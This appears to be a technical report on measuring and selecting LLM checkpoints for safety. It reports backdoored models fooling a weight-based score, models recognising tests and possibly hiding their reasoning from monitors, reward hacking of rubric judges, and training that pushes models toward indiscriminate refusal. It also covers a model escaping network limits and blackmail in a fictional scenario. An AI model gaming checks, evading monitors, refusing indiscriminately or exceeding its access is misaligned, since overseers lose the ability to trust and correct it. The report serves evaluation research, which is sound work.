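Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, built a score that doesn't require running the model. They subtracted the original weights from those of the fine-tuned checkpoint and compared the difference with reference checkpoints. Some references were trained only to comply with harmful requests, some only to refuse them, and some only on harmless tasks such as mathematics and programming.

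The method approximates the weight change of an unknown checkpoint as a mixture of two averages:

weight change ≈ γ_C × (average harmful change) + γ_N × (average non-harmful change)

The score is γ_C / (γ_C + γ_N). For example, if the best fit has γ_C = 0.2 and γ_N = 0.6, the score is 0.25. Doubling every weight change would double both coefficients and leave the score the same, so the score doesn't rise just because a model has had more training. Across the mixtures described below, the score correlated more strongly with the share of harmful training data (0.978) than γ_C alone did (0.917).

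The researchers trained four models of seven to eight billion parameters on sets of 100 examples, varying the share of harmful examples across 19 levels from 0% to 100%. They did ten runs per model at each level, which produced 760 checkpoints. Within each model, the rank correlation between the score and the harmful share was between 0.986 and 0.992.

A larger harmful share also means more harmful prompts, so the score could have reflected the prompts alone. To test this, the researchers trained pairs of models on identical prompts and changed only the answers to the harmful ones, from compliance to refusal. The score rose with the number of harmful prompts when the answers were compliant, and stayed much lower when they were refusals.

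Bao and colleagues found a weaker link between the score and behaviour. They attacked 300 checkpoints with four jailbreak methods. The rank correlation between the score and the attack success rate was 0.93 for Llama but only 0.72 for Mistral. The score is therefore better evidence of what the training data contained than of what the model will do. This makes it more useful to outsiders who receive a model of unknown origin than to developers, who already know their own training data and mainly need to know how the model behaves.

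The score also depends on having the right references. The researchers trained backdoored models to give toxic answers whenever a nonsense word appeared in the prompt. In their validation runs, the word triggered toxic answers at least 99.7% of the time, while ordinary prompts did so at most 0.5% of the time. A backdoored checkpoint scored higher than a clean one only 23% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance, so backdoored checkpoints tended to look safer. Adding backdoored references raised the 23% to 72%.

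As with the activation monitor, the ranking of checkpoints transferred to new training setups better than the scale of the scores did. References from LoRA runs ranked fully fine-tuned checkpoints with correlations of at least 0.916. Other changes to the training settings also preserved the order, but such changes could shift the scores, so a fixed alarm threshold would need checking for each new setup.

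### Behaviour can change while the internal measure stays the same

A model can lose its safety training with little visible change in its activations. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) compared 14 open models, including some that other people had altered to remove their refusals. The study measured how many standard deviations separated harmful from harmless prompts in each model's activations, then tested each model on 20 harmful requests.

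Models with a larger gap complied less often, but the correlation was only −0.55. One altered Llama model had a gap of 5.5, well above the 3.5 that Messenger treats as intact, but its compliance rate was 97%. A composite made up entirely of such internal measures would have passed this model, which could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones but answered the harmful ones anyway. These were finished models, and 20 requests give only a rough compliance rate, but the Llama result is clear enough.

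### Seven kinds of harm in one training run

The seven trait readings come from fairly short fine-tuning runs, whereas an exploratory study by Maruyama and Pace examined 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, an open model, from the randomly initialised network to the finished assistant. At each checkpoint, they computed a direction from harmless prompts to harmful ones for each of seven categories, with up to 1,000 prompts per category: discrimination, drug abuse, financial crime, hate speech, non-violent crime, privacy violations and violence.

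The seven directions followed almost identical curves over training but never merged into one. Violence, drug abuse, financial crime and non-violent crime stayed close to one another throughout, while privacy stayed the furthest apart. Seven safety metrics that correlated this strongly over time would look like a single factor. But the average position of the harmless prompts moved at the same points in training. Much of the shared movement therefore came from a general reorganisation of the model's activations, not from changes specific to harm.

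The study also shows how a test can give good results for the wrong reason. Before the network had learned anything, the directions already ranked a harmful test prompt above a harmless one about 90% of the time. Maruyama and Pace suspected that the test prompts shared words with the prompts that defined the directions. They had a language model rewrite the test prompts with different vocabulary but the same meaning, and the early figure fell to between 60% and 80%. A developer who tracked only the original test would have seen a nearly flat line and concluded that nothing relevant had changed.

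Directions found early in training can also work less well later. Those from the first 10,000 steps separated harmful from harmless prompts well during pretraining but much less well after the model was trained as an assistant. Directions from about step 80,000 onwards worked in both stages. The researchers also added directions to the finished model's activations to see whether this changed how often it refused. The earliest directions mostly made the model produce nonsense or had no consistent effect. Nghiem and colleagues' fixed directions are reasonable for a short fine-tuning run, but a developer monitoring several stages of training would have to check whether the directions still represent the same thing.

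### An apparent recovery that depended on answer length

Tests of a model's actual answers can also mislead. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. They tested checkpoints with eight harmless questions, took 50 answers to each, and had GPT-4o-mini grade the answers.

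Training on the first round of risky advice made the model misaligned. About 40 examples of safe advice then seemed to realign it, and it stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice. This would be remarkable, since it suggests that a tiny amount of good data gives lasting protection.

The researchers then noticed that the safe answers in their training data were much longer than the risky ones. They made new safe answers of similar length and repeated the experiment. The rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model a second time.

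The experiment doesn't show how length had this effect. Longer answers contain more text to learn from, so 40 long examples may have changed the model more than 40 short ones. The model may also have learned to write longer answers, which the judge might have graded more leniently. The first would be a real change in behaviour, while the second would change only the measured number. To tell them apart, a developer could record the average answer length at each checkpoint and compare failure rates among answers of similar length.

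Rao and colleagues also ran StrongREJECT, a standard test of how models respond to harmful requests, and found no strong sign of misalignment. The model's responses to harmful requests had hardly changed, but it had started giving harmful answers to harmless questions. A composite built only from refusal tests would have missed this change.

Changes in the weights were no more informative here. The researchers measured how sharply the LoRA weights changed direction between neighbouring checkpoints, and found a spike around step 200 that didn't coincide with any jump in misaligned answers. Similar fluctuations appeared whether the model was getting better or worse, so a sudden turn in the weights shows only that something changed. These results don't contradict those of Bao and colleagues, who compared the total weight change with known examples of harmful training.

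### What Anthropic saw while training Claude Mythos Preview

Most of these experiments used small open models, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes monitoring a frontier model during reinforcement learning. The company sampled several hundred thousand transcripts of the model's training tasks from across much of the run. Claude Opus 4.6 summarised them and rated each summary for surprising or concerning behaviour. Researchers read summaries and related transcripts at many points during training.

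In about 0.2% of training episodes, the review flagged the model for gaining more access to its computer environment than the task allowed. In about 0.05%, the model tried to get around network restrictions to download data that would let it take a shortcut, and it succeeded in about 0.01% of episodes.

If a failure happens in 0.05% of cases, a test with 500 prompts has a 78% chance of missing it, while 300,000 transcripts would contain about 150 examples of it. Training transcripts are therefore useful for finding out which failures exist. Like OpenAI's misalignment flags, they are less suitable for comparing checkpoints, because the tasks can change during the run. The card also doesn't break down its rates by checkpoint.

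Anthropic also did a 24-hour check before allowing wide internal use of an early version. Staff ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel, including a large automated behavioural audit and a replay of a week of real coding requests. They found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. The most concerning behaviours appeared only later, during monitored internal use. Anthropic says the check missed them because it included too few long tasks in which the model works on its own, the worst behaviours are rare, and the short deadline drew attention to the most blatant failures.

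The company counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with earlier versions of the model, and changed the training several times in response. The final model took reckless or destructive actions less often than its predecessors, but the consequences tended to be worse because it was more capable. A composite of failure rates would have shown only the drop in frequency.

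## What happens when the score is used to choose a checkpoint?

A developer who has scored 20 checkpoints will want to release the safest one. Choosing it by score doesn't change any of the models, unlike training on the score, which the next section covers. But part of the top checkpoint's lead probably comes from measurement errors that happened to favor it, so it is probably less safe than its score indicates.

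### How much the winner's score exaggerates

Suppose that a higher score is safer, and write the measured score of a checkpoint as

M = G + e

where G is its true safety and e is the measurement error. Both vary from checkpoint to checkpoint, independently and with a normal distribution, and the errors average zero. The score is then unbiased for any checkpoint that the developer picks in advance. Among checkpoints with unusually high scores, however, some are really safer and others were lucky. On average, the true part of a checkpoint's lead over the others is a fixed share of it, which statisticians call the reliability of the score:

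R = σ_G² / (σ_G² + σ_e²)

If true safety and error each have a variance of 1, the reliability is 0.5 and the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The highest of 20 normally distributed scores is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The selected checkpoint's score will therefore be about 1.87 × 1.41 = 2.64 units above average, but its true safety will be only about 1.32 units above average.

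Choosing by score was still worthwhile, since a checkpoint picked at random would have had no lead. Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* likewise argues that with errors of this simple kind, the option with the highest score is still the best bet, and only the estimate of its quality needs correcting.

The overstatement grows with the number of candidates and shrinks as the score becomes more reliable. In this table, true safety always has a standard deviation of 1.

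| Candidates | Overstatement, reliability 0.8 | Overstatement, reliability 0.5 | Overstatement, reliability 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 0.26 | 0.82 | 2.08 |
| 20 | 0.42 | 1.32 | 3.34 |
| 100 | 0.56 | 1.77 | 4.49 |

With 100 candidates and a reliability of 0.2, the winner looks 5.6 units better than average and is 1.1 units better.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that a decision-maker who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment even if every estimate is unbiased. With three equally good options and errors with a standard deviation of 1, the expected disappointment is 0.85. It falls to 0.54 if the options' true values are one unit apart, and to 0.07 if they are three units apart. (These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54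 because of a simulation error.) The curse is thus worst when the options are nearly equal, as neighbouring checkpoints from one run often are.

Checkpoint noise counted as error when the question was whether a run had lastingly changed. But a checkpoint released without further training keeps its behaviour, so a temporary dip in its failure rate is a real advantage and belongs in G. That advantage may disappear if training continues.

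### Mistaking selection for a lenient judge

A released model can also disappoint because the judge was too lenient with every checkpoint. In *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?*, Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022) separated the effect of this kind of systematic error from the effect of selection, using 5,610 decisions about transport projects in California. Total costs exceeded the estimates by $2.77 billion. About 24% of the overrun came from systematic underestimation, and the rest from choosing the projects with the lowest estimates.

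In a simulation where systematic bias caused 44% of the disappointment, an analysis of only the chosen options attributed all of the disappointment to bias. An AI developer could easily make this mistake, because it learns how a model behaves in real use only for the checkpoints it releases. If those checkpoints keep performing worse than their scores predicted, the developer may spend months making the judge stricter when most of the gap came from selecting the highest-scoring checkpoints. To separate the two causes, the developer also needs the scores of the checkpoints it rejected.

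### Goodhart's law without any training

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop working once people use it as a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, two of which require only selection. Regressional Goodhart is the effect calculated above, where selecting for a high score also selects for error. Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches cases so unusual that the normal relation between score and goal no longer holds.

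A damaged checkpoint would be such a case. If one of the 20 produced only empty answers, it would never help with a harmful request, deceive, flatter or cheat. Its average failure rate on those four metrics would be 0%, compared with about 10% for its neighbours. Leaving over-refusal out of the composite is a sensible default for monitoring, but here it would lead the developer to choose the broken checkpoint. If over-refusal were included and empty answers counted as refusals, the checkpoint's five-metric average would be 20% and it would not be chosen. A developer who uses a composite to choose a checkpoint therefore needs a minimum standard for usefulness, even if the monitoring score has none.

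*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional effects to interpolation and extremal effects to extrapolation. A developer who knows how reliable the score is can correct for regression, but past data provide little evidence of whether the relation between score and goal will break down outside their range. *Goodhart Taxonomy* illustrates such a breakdown with an example in which the score and goal are correlated, and no option can be more than a certain distance from average on the two combined. A moderate search finds options that do well on both, but an enormous search finds the option with the highest possible score, which is only average on the goal. Choosing among twenty healthy checkpoints from one run is a very moderate search, but choosing among thousands of combinations of training data and settings might not be.

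The distribution of the errors matters too. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed errors do little damage, but if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme true values, then among the top scorers a higher score can mean a worse option. Suppose each checkpoint has a 5% chance of a grading fault that makes the judge pass everything. With 20 candidates, there is a 64% chance that at least one has the fault, and that checkpoint will probably get the highest score. Its expected true safety is only average, so choosing it is no better than choosing at random. Somebody should read a sample of the winner's answers before accepting it.

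### When a composite makes selection safer

Combining metrics makes the score more reliable if the metrics measure the same true value and their errors are uncorrelated. The next table shows the best of 20 candidate checkpoints under different assumptions. The true value and the error in each metric both have a variance of 1.

| Score | Reliability | True gain | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One metric | 0.50 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
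| Four metrics of one trait, independent errors | 0.80 | 1.67 | 0.42 |
| Four metrics of one trait, errors correlated at 0.5 | 0.62 | 1.46 | 0.92 |
| Four metrics of one trait, identical errors | 0.50 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| Four metrics of unrelated traits, independent errors | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

In the best case, averaging four metrics leads to a safer choice and a much smaller overstatement. In the last row, averaging shrinks the real differences between checkpoints as much as the errors, so half of the winner's apparent lead is still due to chance. Nobody yet knows how closely deception, sycophancy and reward hacking rise and fall together within a large training run.

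If a shared judge is more lenient with some checkpoints than with others, the metrics' errors become more alike, as in the lower rows of the table. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of models that score answers, gives the hypothetical example of a scorer that has learned to give long answers higher scores because good answers tend to be long. Selecting on its scores then produces longer answers that are no better. If one judge with this bias grades four safety metrics, it inflates all four scores for the checkpoint with the longest answers, and averaging them doesn't remove the error. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card* raises a related concern about Anthropic's recent testing, where the evaluators come largely from the same model family as the model being tested, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

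A composite also cannot correct for a blind spot that all its components share. If no component measures a behaviour and it is unrelated to the score, the selected checkpoint will on average be no better or worse on it than the rest. But selection can favour a bad trait that improves the score. Suppose five of the 20 checkpoints recognise the tests and behave better during them, which raises their scores by one standard deviation, and the 20 are otherwise equally safe. One of these five will be selected about 70% of the time, although they make up only a quarter of the candidates.

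### The dispute over testing Claude 4

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes repeated testing of many checkpoints, which it calls snapshots. For dangerous capabilities, such as helping to develop biological weapons, the company gave its decision-makers the scores of every snapshot. This is cautious because the highest of many scores exaggerates the danger.

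Test results on unsafe behaviour led to changes in training. Experts passed the problems they found to the fine-tuning team, which improved later versions. For example, early snapshots obeyed instructions to plan terrorist attacks or buy fentanyl. Anthropic found it had accidentally left out a relevant dataset. It restored the dataset and made several other changes before the problem was largely gone. Apollo Research tested one early snapshot and advised against deploying it. Anthropic had no Apollo results for the final model, but believed, based on similar scenarios of its own, that the final model's behaviour was roughly in line with that of other deployed models.

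Critics of the card objected that such a process proves little, because a developer that keeps testing and adjusting until most tests pass will end up with a model that passes most of them, whether or not it is safe. The model might have become safe, but it might also have learned to behave well only in situations like the tested ones, or recognised the tests and hidden its real tendencies. It might also be the first checkpoint that passed by luck in a series that would mostly fail similar tests. The critics wanted some evaluations reserved for the final checkpoint, and more outside testing of that checkpoint.

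Suppose a developer requires at most 20 failures on 500 prompts (4%), and the model's true failure rate is 6%. The model has about a 3% chance of passing one test by luck. If the developer makes 20 adjustments that don't change the true rate and tests each version on new prompts, the chance that at least one passes is about 48%. Reusing the same prompts would lower this chance, but would also make it easier for the adjustments to fit those prompts.

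Researchers who worked on the assessment disputed this description of their work. Most of their evidence came from people and programs searching for bad behaviour, not from fixed sets of prompts. They had documented some problems, such as the model's willingness to blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario, without training specifically against them. They did not strictly separate the tests that guided training from the tests that judged the result, but when a test had strongly influenced training, they gave more weight to others. They also thought that a deceptive model would probably have shown signs of deception in some earlier snapshot.

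The system card supports part of this reply. The investigator model in Anthropic's automated audit followed 207 human-written instructions and adapted its questions to the answers, which makes the test harder to memorise. Anthropic did use a small number of prompts derived from these audits in reinforcement learning, but it judged the effect on the results to be minor and added instructions that approached the same behaviours from other angles. However, a single judge, Claude Sonnet 3.7, scored all ten dimensions of the audit.

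The researchers conceded the critics' deeper point, that adjusting a model until the best available search finds nothing wrong has much the same weakness as adjusting it until it passes a fixed test. An adaptive search probably delays the problem, since the model has more to fit, but doesn't remove it. The researchers added that the assessment was never meant as a safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough to use. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes Anthropic's later attempt at one, a 60-page report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 that took six months and covered nine routes to catastrophic harm.

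### Correcting the winner's score

Suppose a developer tests 20 checkpoints on the four metrics that rose in the running example, with 500 prompts per metric and a separate set of prompts for each checkpoint. The metrics are failure rates, so lower is safer here. The four-metric averages have a mean of 10.0% and a standard deviation of 0.93 points. Sampling error alone would give a standard deviation of about 0.66 points. The variance of the true rates is about 0.93² − 0.66² = 0.43, almost the same as the error variance of 0.44, so the reliability is about 0.5. The best of the 20 checkpoints will typically have a measured rate 1.74 points below the mean, or 8.3%.

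The cheapest correction is to shrink this estimate towards the mean in proportion to the reliability:

corrected rate = 10.0 − 0.5 × 1.74 = 9.1%

This shrinking is a simple case of the Bayesian adjustment that Smith and Winkler recommend. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö prove that choosing by such estimates removes the expected disappointment if the assumed distributions are right. Shrinking needs no further prompts, but 20 checkpoints give only a rough estimate of the reliability. It could easily be 0.3, which would make the corrected rate 9.5%, or 0.6, which would make it 9.0%.

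Shrinking leaves the checkpoints in the same order if they all had the same number of prompts, but otherwise it can change which one wins. For example, a score of 8.0% on only 125 prompts per metric has a reliability of about 0.2, which gives a corrected rate of 9.6%. That checkpoint looked better than the 8.3% checkpoint mainly because its test was noisier.

The developer can get a more precise estimate by testing the selected checkpoint on 500 new prompts per metric. These prompts did not influence the choice, so the new result is unbiased, with a standard error of 0.66 points. If the retest gives 9.7%, the developer can combine it with the corrected rate of 9.1%, which deserves twice the weight under these assumptions. The combined estimate is (2 × 9.1 + 9.7) / 3, or 9.3%, with a standard error of about 0.4 points. A developer that had set a limit of 9% would have released this checkpoint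 on its original score, but would now have to reconsider.

The retest takes 2,000 answers, compared with the 40,000 already collected from the 20 checkpoints, so the main work is writing the prompts. These need to be new scenarios, because rewordings of the old ones would repeat some of the same chance errors. A retest with the same judge also repeats the judge's mistakes, so people should grade some of the answers. A retest is unbiased only for the checkpoint it was meant to check. If the winner fails and the developer works down the list until a checkpoint passes, selection again biases the passing result.

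Comparing fewer checkpoints reduces the overstatement, but it also reduces the true gain. In the example with equal variances, going from 20 candidates to five lowers both from 1.32 to 0.82 units. When ordinary error is the only concern, it is better to compare all 20 and correct the winner's score. If the developer fears that the top score belongs to an abnormal model, *Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests quantilization, which in its simplest form means picking at random from the best few. Picking from the top five of 20 would lower the expected true gain from 1.32 to 0.86 units, which is a large loss when someone could inspect the winner instead.

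A developer can hold one metric out of the selection score and lose very little of the true gain. If four metrics measure one trait with independent errors, choosing by three of them lowers the true gain only from 1.67 to 1.62 units, and the fourth then gives an unbiased measurement of the chosen checkpoint. The best metric to hold out overlaps with the selection metrics but uses different prompts and a different judge. If the held-out metric is the only one that covers a behaviour, the developer cannot select on that behaviour and can expect the chosen checkpoint to be only average on it.

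Keeping a metric held out also takes discipline. If the final checkpoint fails on it, the developer will want to fix the problem and test again, but the metric is then no longer held out, because its result has influenced development. A developer that expects several such rounds could prepare several held-out sets and retire each one after it has influenced a decision.

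## What happens when a model is trained to improve the score?

Training on the composite score creates new models, unlike choosing a checkpoint, and every training step moves the weights toward whatever improves the score. The composite becomes an optimisation target directly if the developer uses it as the reward in reinforcement learning, and more slowly if a team keeps changing the training data until the score improves.

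### The cheapest change gets the most training

Suppose that training can improve component *k* by an amount x_k, that the component has weight w_k in the score, and that the cost of improving it grows with the square of the improvement. The cost stands for everything that holds a change back, such as the difficulty of learning it or the reward it loses on other tasks. Training then looks for the changes that maximise

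Σ_k (w_k x_k − ½ c_k x_k²)

where c_k sets how steeply the cost rises. The best size for each change is x_k = w_k / c_k.

A model can lower its measured deception rate by learning to admit when a task is unfinished, or by learning phrases that the judge wrongly scores as candour. The judge scores both the same way, so they have equal weight. If the phrases are a tenth as hard to learn, training changes the model's phrasing ten times as much as it changes how often the model admits a task is unfinished, and ten elevenths of the improvement in the score is superficial. Doubling the optimization pressure doubles both changes, so the superficial share stays the same.

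A change that improves several components of the score is rewarded with the sum of their weights. Refusing more often is one such change, because a model that refuses a task can't falsely report finishing it, flatter the user in its answer, or cheat on a test. If the weights are equal and the changes are equally hard to make, training would move the model four times as far toward refusing as toward a change that improves only one of the four failure rates.

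Suppose the later checkpoint in the running example learns to refuse one prompt in five at random and changes in no other way.

| Metric | Later checkpoint | After refusing one prompt in five |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | 6% | 4.8% |
| Deception | 8% | 6.4% |
| Sycophancy | 23% | 18.4% |
| Reward hacking | 13% | 10.4% |
| Average of these four | 12.5% | 10.0% |
| Over-refusal | 5% | 24% |

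The four-metric average returns exactly to its baseline value, as if further training had repaired the damage. The plain five-metric average worsens from 11.0% to 12.8% because it counts needless refusals as failures. But if the developer had reversed the sign of over-refusal to detect loosening, the composite would improve from 9.0 to 3.2. The reversed composite is reasonable for monitoring, but using it as a reward would push the model toward refusing everything.

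Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that a model can raise an aggregate safety score by refusing indiscriminately. Five of their eight benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests, and only one is designed to penalise needless refusals.

Weights chosen for detection can be just as unsuitable for training. If a failure rate has a negative weight, as in an earlier example, training could improve the score by raising that rate.

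### Why correlated metrics come apart

Training a model on one metric may not improve the others, even if they have always moved together. Suppose a judge's honesty score is the sum of real honesty and candid-sounding phrases, and a second metric measures real honesty exactly. If real honesty varied across earlier checkpoints with a standard deviation of 1, and the phrases varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.3, the two metrics correlate at 0.96.

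Training on the judge's score then raises real honesty by 1 unit and the phrases by 10, so the judge's score rises by 11. Based on the old relation between the metrics, the second metric should rise by about 10, but it rises by 1. The correlation was high because the phrases hadn't varied much before, which didn't rule out a large change in them under training.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly describes a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias, and random noise. A constant bias doesn't distort comparisons between checkpoints. Reward hacking occurs when training makes the average bias grow.

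There is direct evidence that correlations fall during training, although it comes from reward models. A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer they would prefer, and its prediction serves as the reward. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) built 25 reward models for each task and size by pretraining a model five times from different random seeds and fine-tuning each version five times. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. The researchers then trained a model to summarise Reddit posts, using one reward model as the reward, and every 2,000 steps they compared how pairs of reward models ranked the same summaries. The rankings agreed less as training went on, especially when the trained model was only weakly constrained to stay close to its starting point.

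Training a model to improve the score makes the composite worse at detecting declines. Suppose four behaviours each get worse by 1.5 standard errors, with independent errors. The sum of the four z-values detects this 91% of the time. If training has instead made one of the four metrics look three standard errors better, the sum detects the decline in the other three only 19% of the time. One of those three metrics on its own would detect its decline 44% of the time. Hotelling's T-squared would still detect a change about 91% of the time, but it also responds to improvements, which the developer expects during safety training.

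### Early experiments with reward models

The standard measurements of this problem come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings are expensive, so the study used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against a smaller reward model and scored the results with the gold model.

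The gold score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. The researchers measured how far the language model had moved with the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities it gives to answers before and after training. With *d* as the square root of this divergence, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

when the language model wrote *n* answers and the reward model picked the best one, and

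R(d) = d(α − β log d)

under reinforcement learning. Here α describes the early gain, and β how quickly it wears off. The first curve peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. The second peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The researchers chose the first formula from data with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it went on to predict the results with up to 60,000.

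The researchers think the main cause of the decline is that training produces answers unlike any that the reward model learned from. Random error in the reward model can't explain it. If the errors are normally distributed and independent of quality, as in the previous section, a higher score still means a better answer on average. Larger reward models and more data reduced the damage. Starting with a larger language model made little difference, since a version with six billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion.

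The gold model was only a stand-in for people, and the researchers did not expect their models to be capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately. But *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that the same rise and fall also appears when developers train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model.

### Training on a list of criteria

More recent experiments train models on rewards that are closer to a composite safety score. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, each prompt has a list of criteria, a judge decides which ones an answer meets, and the reward is usually the weighted share of criteria met.

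*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model in this way to answer medical questions. The researchers measured coverage, the score on the kind of criteria used in training, and appropriateness, the score on doctor-written criteria never used in training. One appropriateness criterion is whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it in text. The researchers then changed the reward in several ways.

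| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum with shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, each group all or nothing | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall judgement | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with conditions for automatic failure | 35.0 | 36.8 |

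With a weighted sum, the score used in training rose by more than five points while the held-out score fell by more than half. Most of the fall came early. In a repeat of the experiment, appropriateness dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 steps.

The researchers could have predicted this from the reward alone. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by 0.9 points, a smaller change than a harmless paraphrase caused. Before training on a safety composite, a developer could run the same check by adding disclaimers to answers, lengthening them or replacing some with refusals.

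Changing the weights didn't help. The quadratic model suggests this is because the weights have to differ as much as the criteria differ in how hard they are to improve, which nobody knows. Grouping criteria can make improving the difficult ones worth more. Suppose a model meets three criteria independently, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. In a weighted sum with equal weights, a one-point improvement in any of them is worth the same. If the group counts only when all three hold, improving one is worth the product of the other two probabilities, so the difficult criterion is worth 0.81 and the easy ones 0.18 each.

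A safety test could pair each harmful request with a similar harmless one and count the pair as passed only if the model refuses the first and answers the second. A model that handles 94% of the harmful requests and 95% of the harmless ones correctly would pass about 89% of pairs if its errors were independent. A model that refuses everything would pass none, although it would score 50% on a plain average of the two rates.

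Even the best reward in the table left appropriateness well below its starting point. All-or-nothing scoring was not essential, since a version with partial credit for each group reached 36.3. The damage also depends on the criteria. With a weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 29 points in medicine, 11 in science and 7 in dialogue, but rose by 16 in creative and other writing, for reasons the researchers could not establish.

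A weak judge adds to the problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used three stronger models to check criteria that the training judge had just started to count as met. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, the share that all three rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. In about a third of the 53,447 wrong decisions, the criterion required two things and the answer contained only one.

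All of these experiments measured the quality of answers, not safety, so the effects won't be the same size for safety composites. The mechanism probably still applies, because a safety composite used as a reward is also a weighted sum of a judge's decisions. Refusing may make the problem worse, since a model can refuse nearly any prompt and medical rubrics offer no equally simple shortcut. There is also little evidence that larger models avoid the problem. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical experiment with 14 and 32 billion parameters instead of seven billion, the share of wrong decisions rose by about 25 percentage points each time.

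### When the model recognises the test

A safety score can also improve because the model has become better at noticing tests. If a model recognises a share *q* of the test prompts, the measured failure rate is

q × (failure rate when it recognises a test) + (1 − q) × (failure rate when it doesn't)

A rise in *q* can therefore change the score while both failure rates stay the same.

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, March 2026) reports that the share of alignment-test answers in which o3's reasoning said it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% during a stretch of reinforcement learning. The training was meant to improve capabilities and included no alignment tests. Suppose a model recognised tests at these rates and never failed one that it recognised. If its true four-metric average stayed at 12.5%, the measured average would fall from about 12.3%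 to 9.9%. In the running example, that is 2.4 standard errors, enough to count as a significant improvement. Composites are best at detecting this kind of change because recognising tests improves every component at once.

o3 didn't behave that simply. In one test, the model submits private answers to a survey and then has to give a safety board a copy. o3 reasoned more and more about who might be checking, but misaligned actions were about as common at the end of this training as at the start. In another, the model learns that a high score will block its deployment. Between the end of the capabilities training and the released model, reasoning about grading or oversight rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of answers, and misaligned actions rose too, from 1.7% to 10.8%.

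The hardest result to interpret comes from a test of whether the model falsifies a log. Over the same period, misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or stopped writing down its thoughts about the test. A composite score would improve equally in both cases. More generally, training a model against a monitor can teach it to avoid detection rather than behave better.

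In its post on how it measures alignment, OpenAI compared models' behaviour in tests and in real use. Models that scored better on the evaluation also tended to do better in production, but the rates differed between the two settings. Unexpectedly, models that reasoned a lot about grading and oversight respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases. OpenAI's experiments suggest that this is partly due to what a model believes the test rewards. For instance, a model might conclude that the test rewards finishing the task above all else.

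A score can therefore rank models correctly and still misstate how often they fail. OpenAI published no figures with this finding, and it compared different models, not checkpoints of one model. Within a training run, a constant gap between test and production does no harm, but the gap may change if the model gets better at recognising tests. A developer can track how often the model mentions being tested and report this alongside the composite, although the model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

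### A limit for each component

A developer can set a limit for each component and stop rewarding improvement beyond it, rather than training on a weighted sum. In the quadratic model, an easily improved component that needs to improve by two units then improves by two instead of ten.

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. The reward had two components. One compared the wording of each reply with a reference reply, and the other checked whether the two replies had the same purpose, such as asking a question. The researchers used an average of other text metrics to estimate true quality. When they trained on either component alone, this estimate rose and then fell. The best stopping points changed when they considered both components together,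 because the components were correlated.

The researchers then let the weights change during training. A component's weight rises while its score is below the limit and falls while its score is above it. In the version that did best, the weight can become negative, which pushes the score back down to the limit. This version gave better quality than fixed weights when they tuned both methods with ten preliminary runs. It also held up better when they trained three times as long. But limits 10% too high or too low gave worse results, and finding the right limits required measuring true quality.

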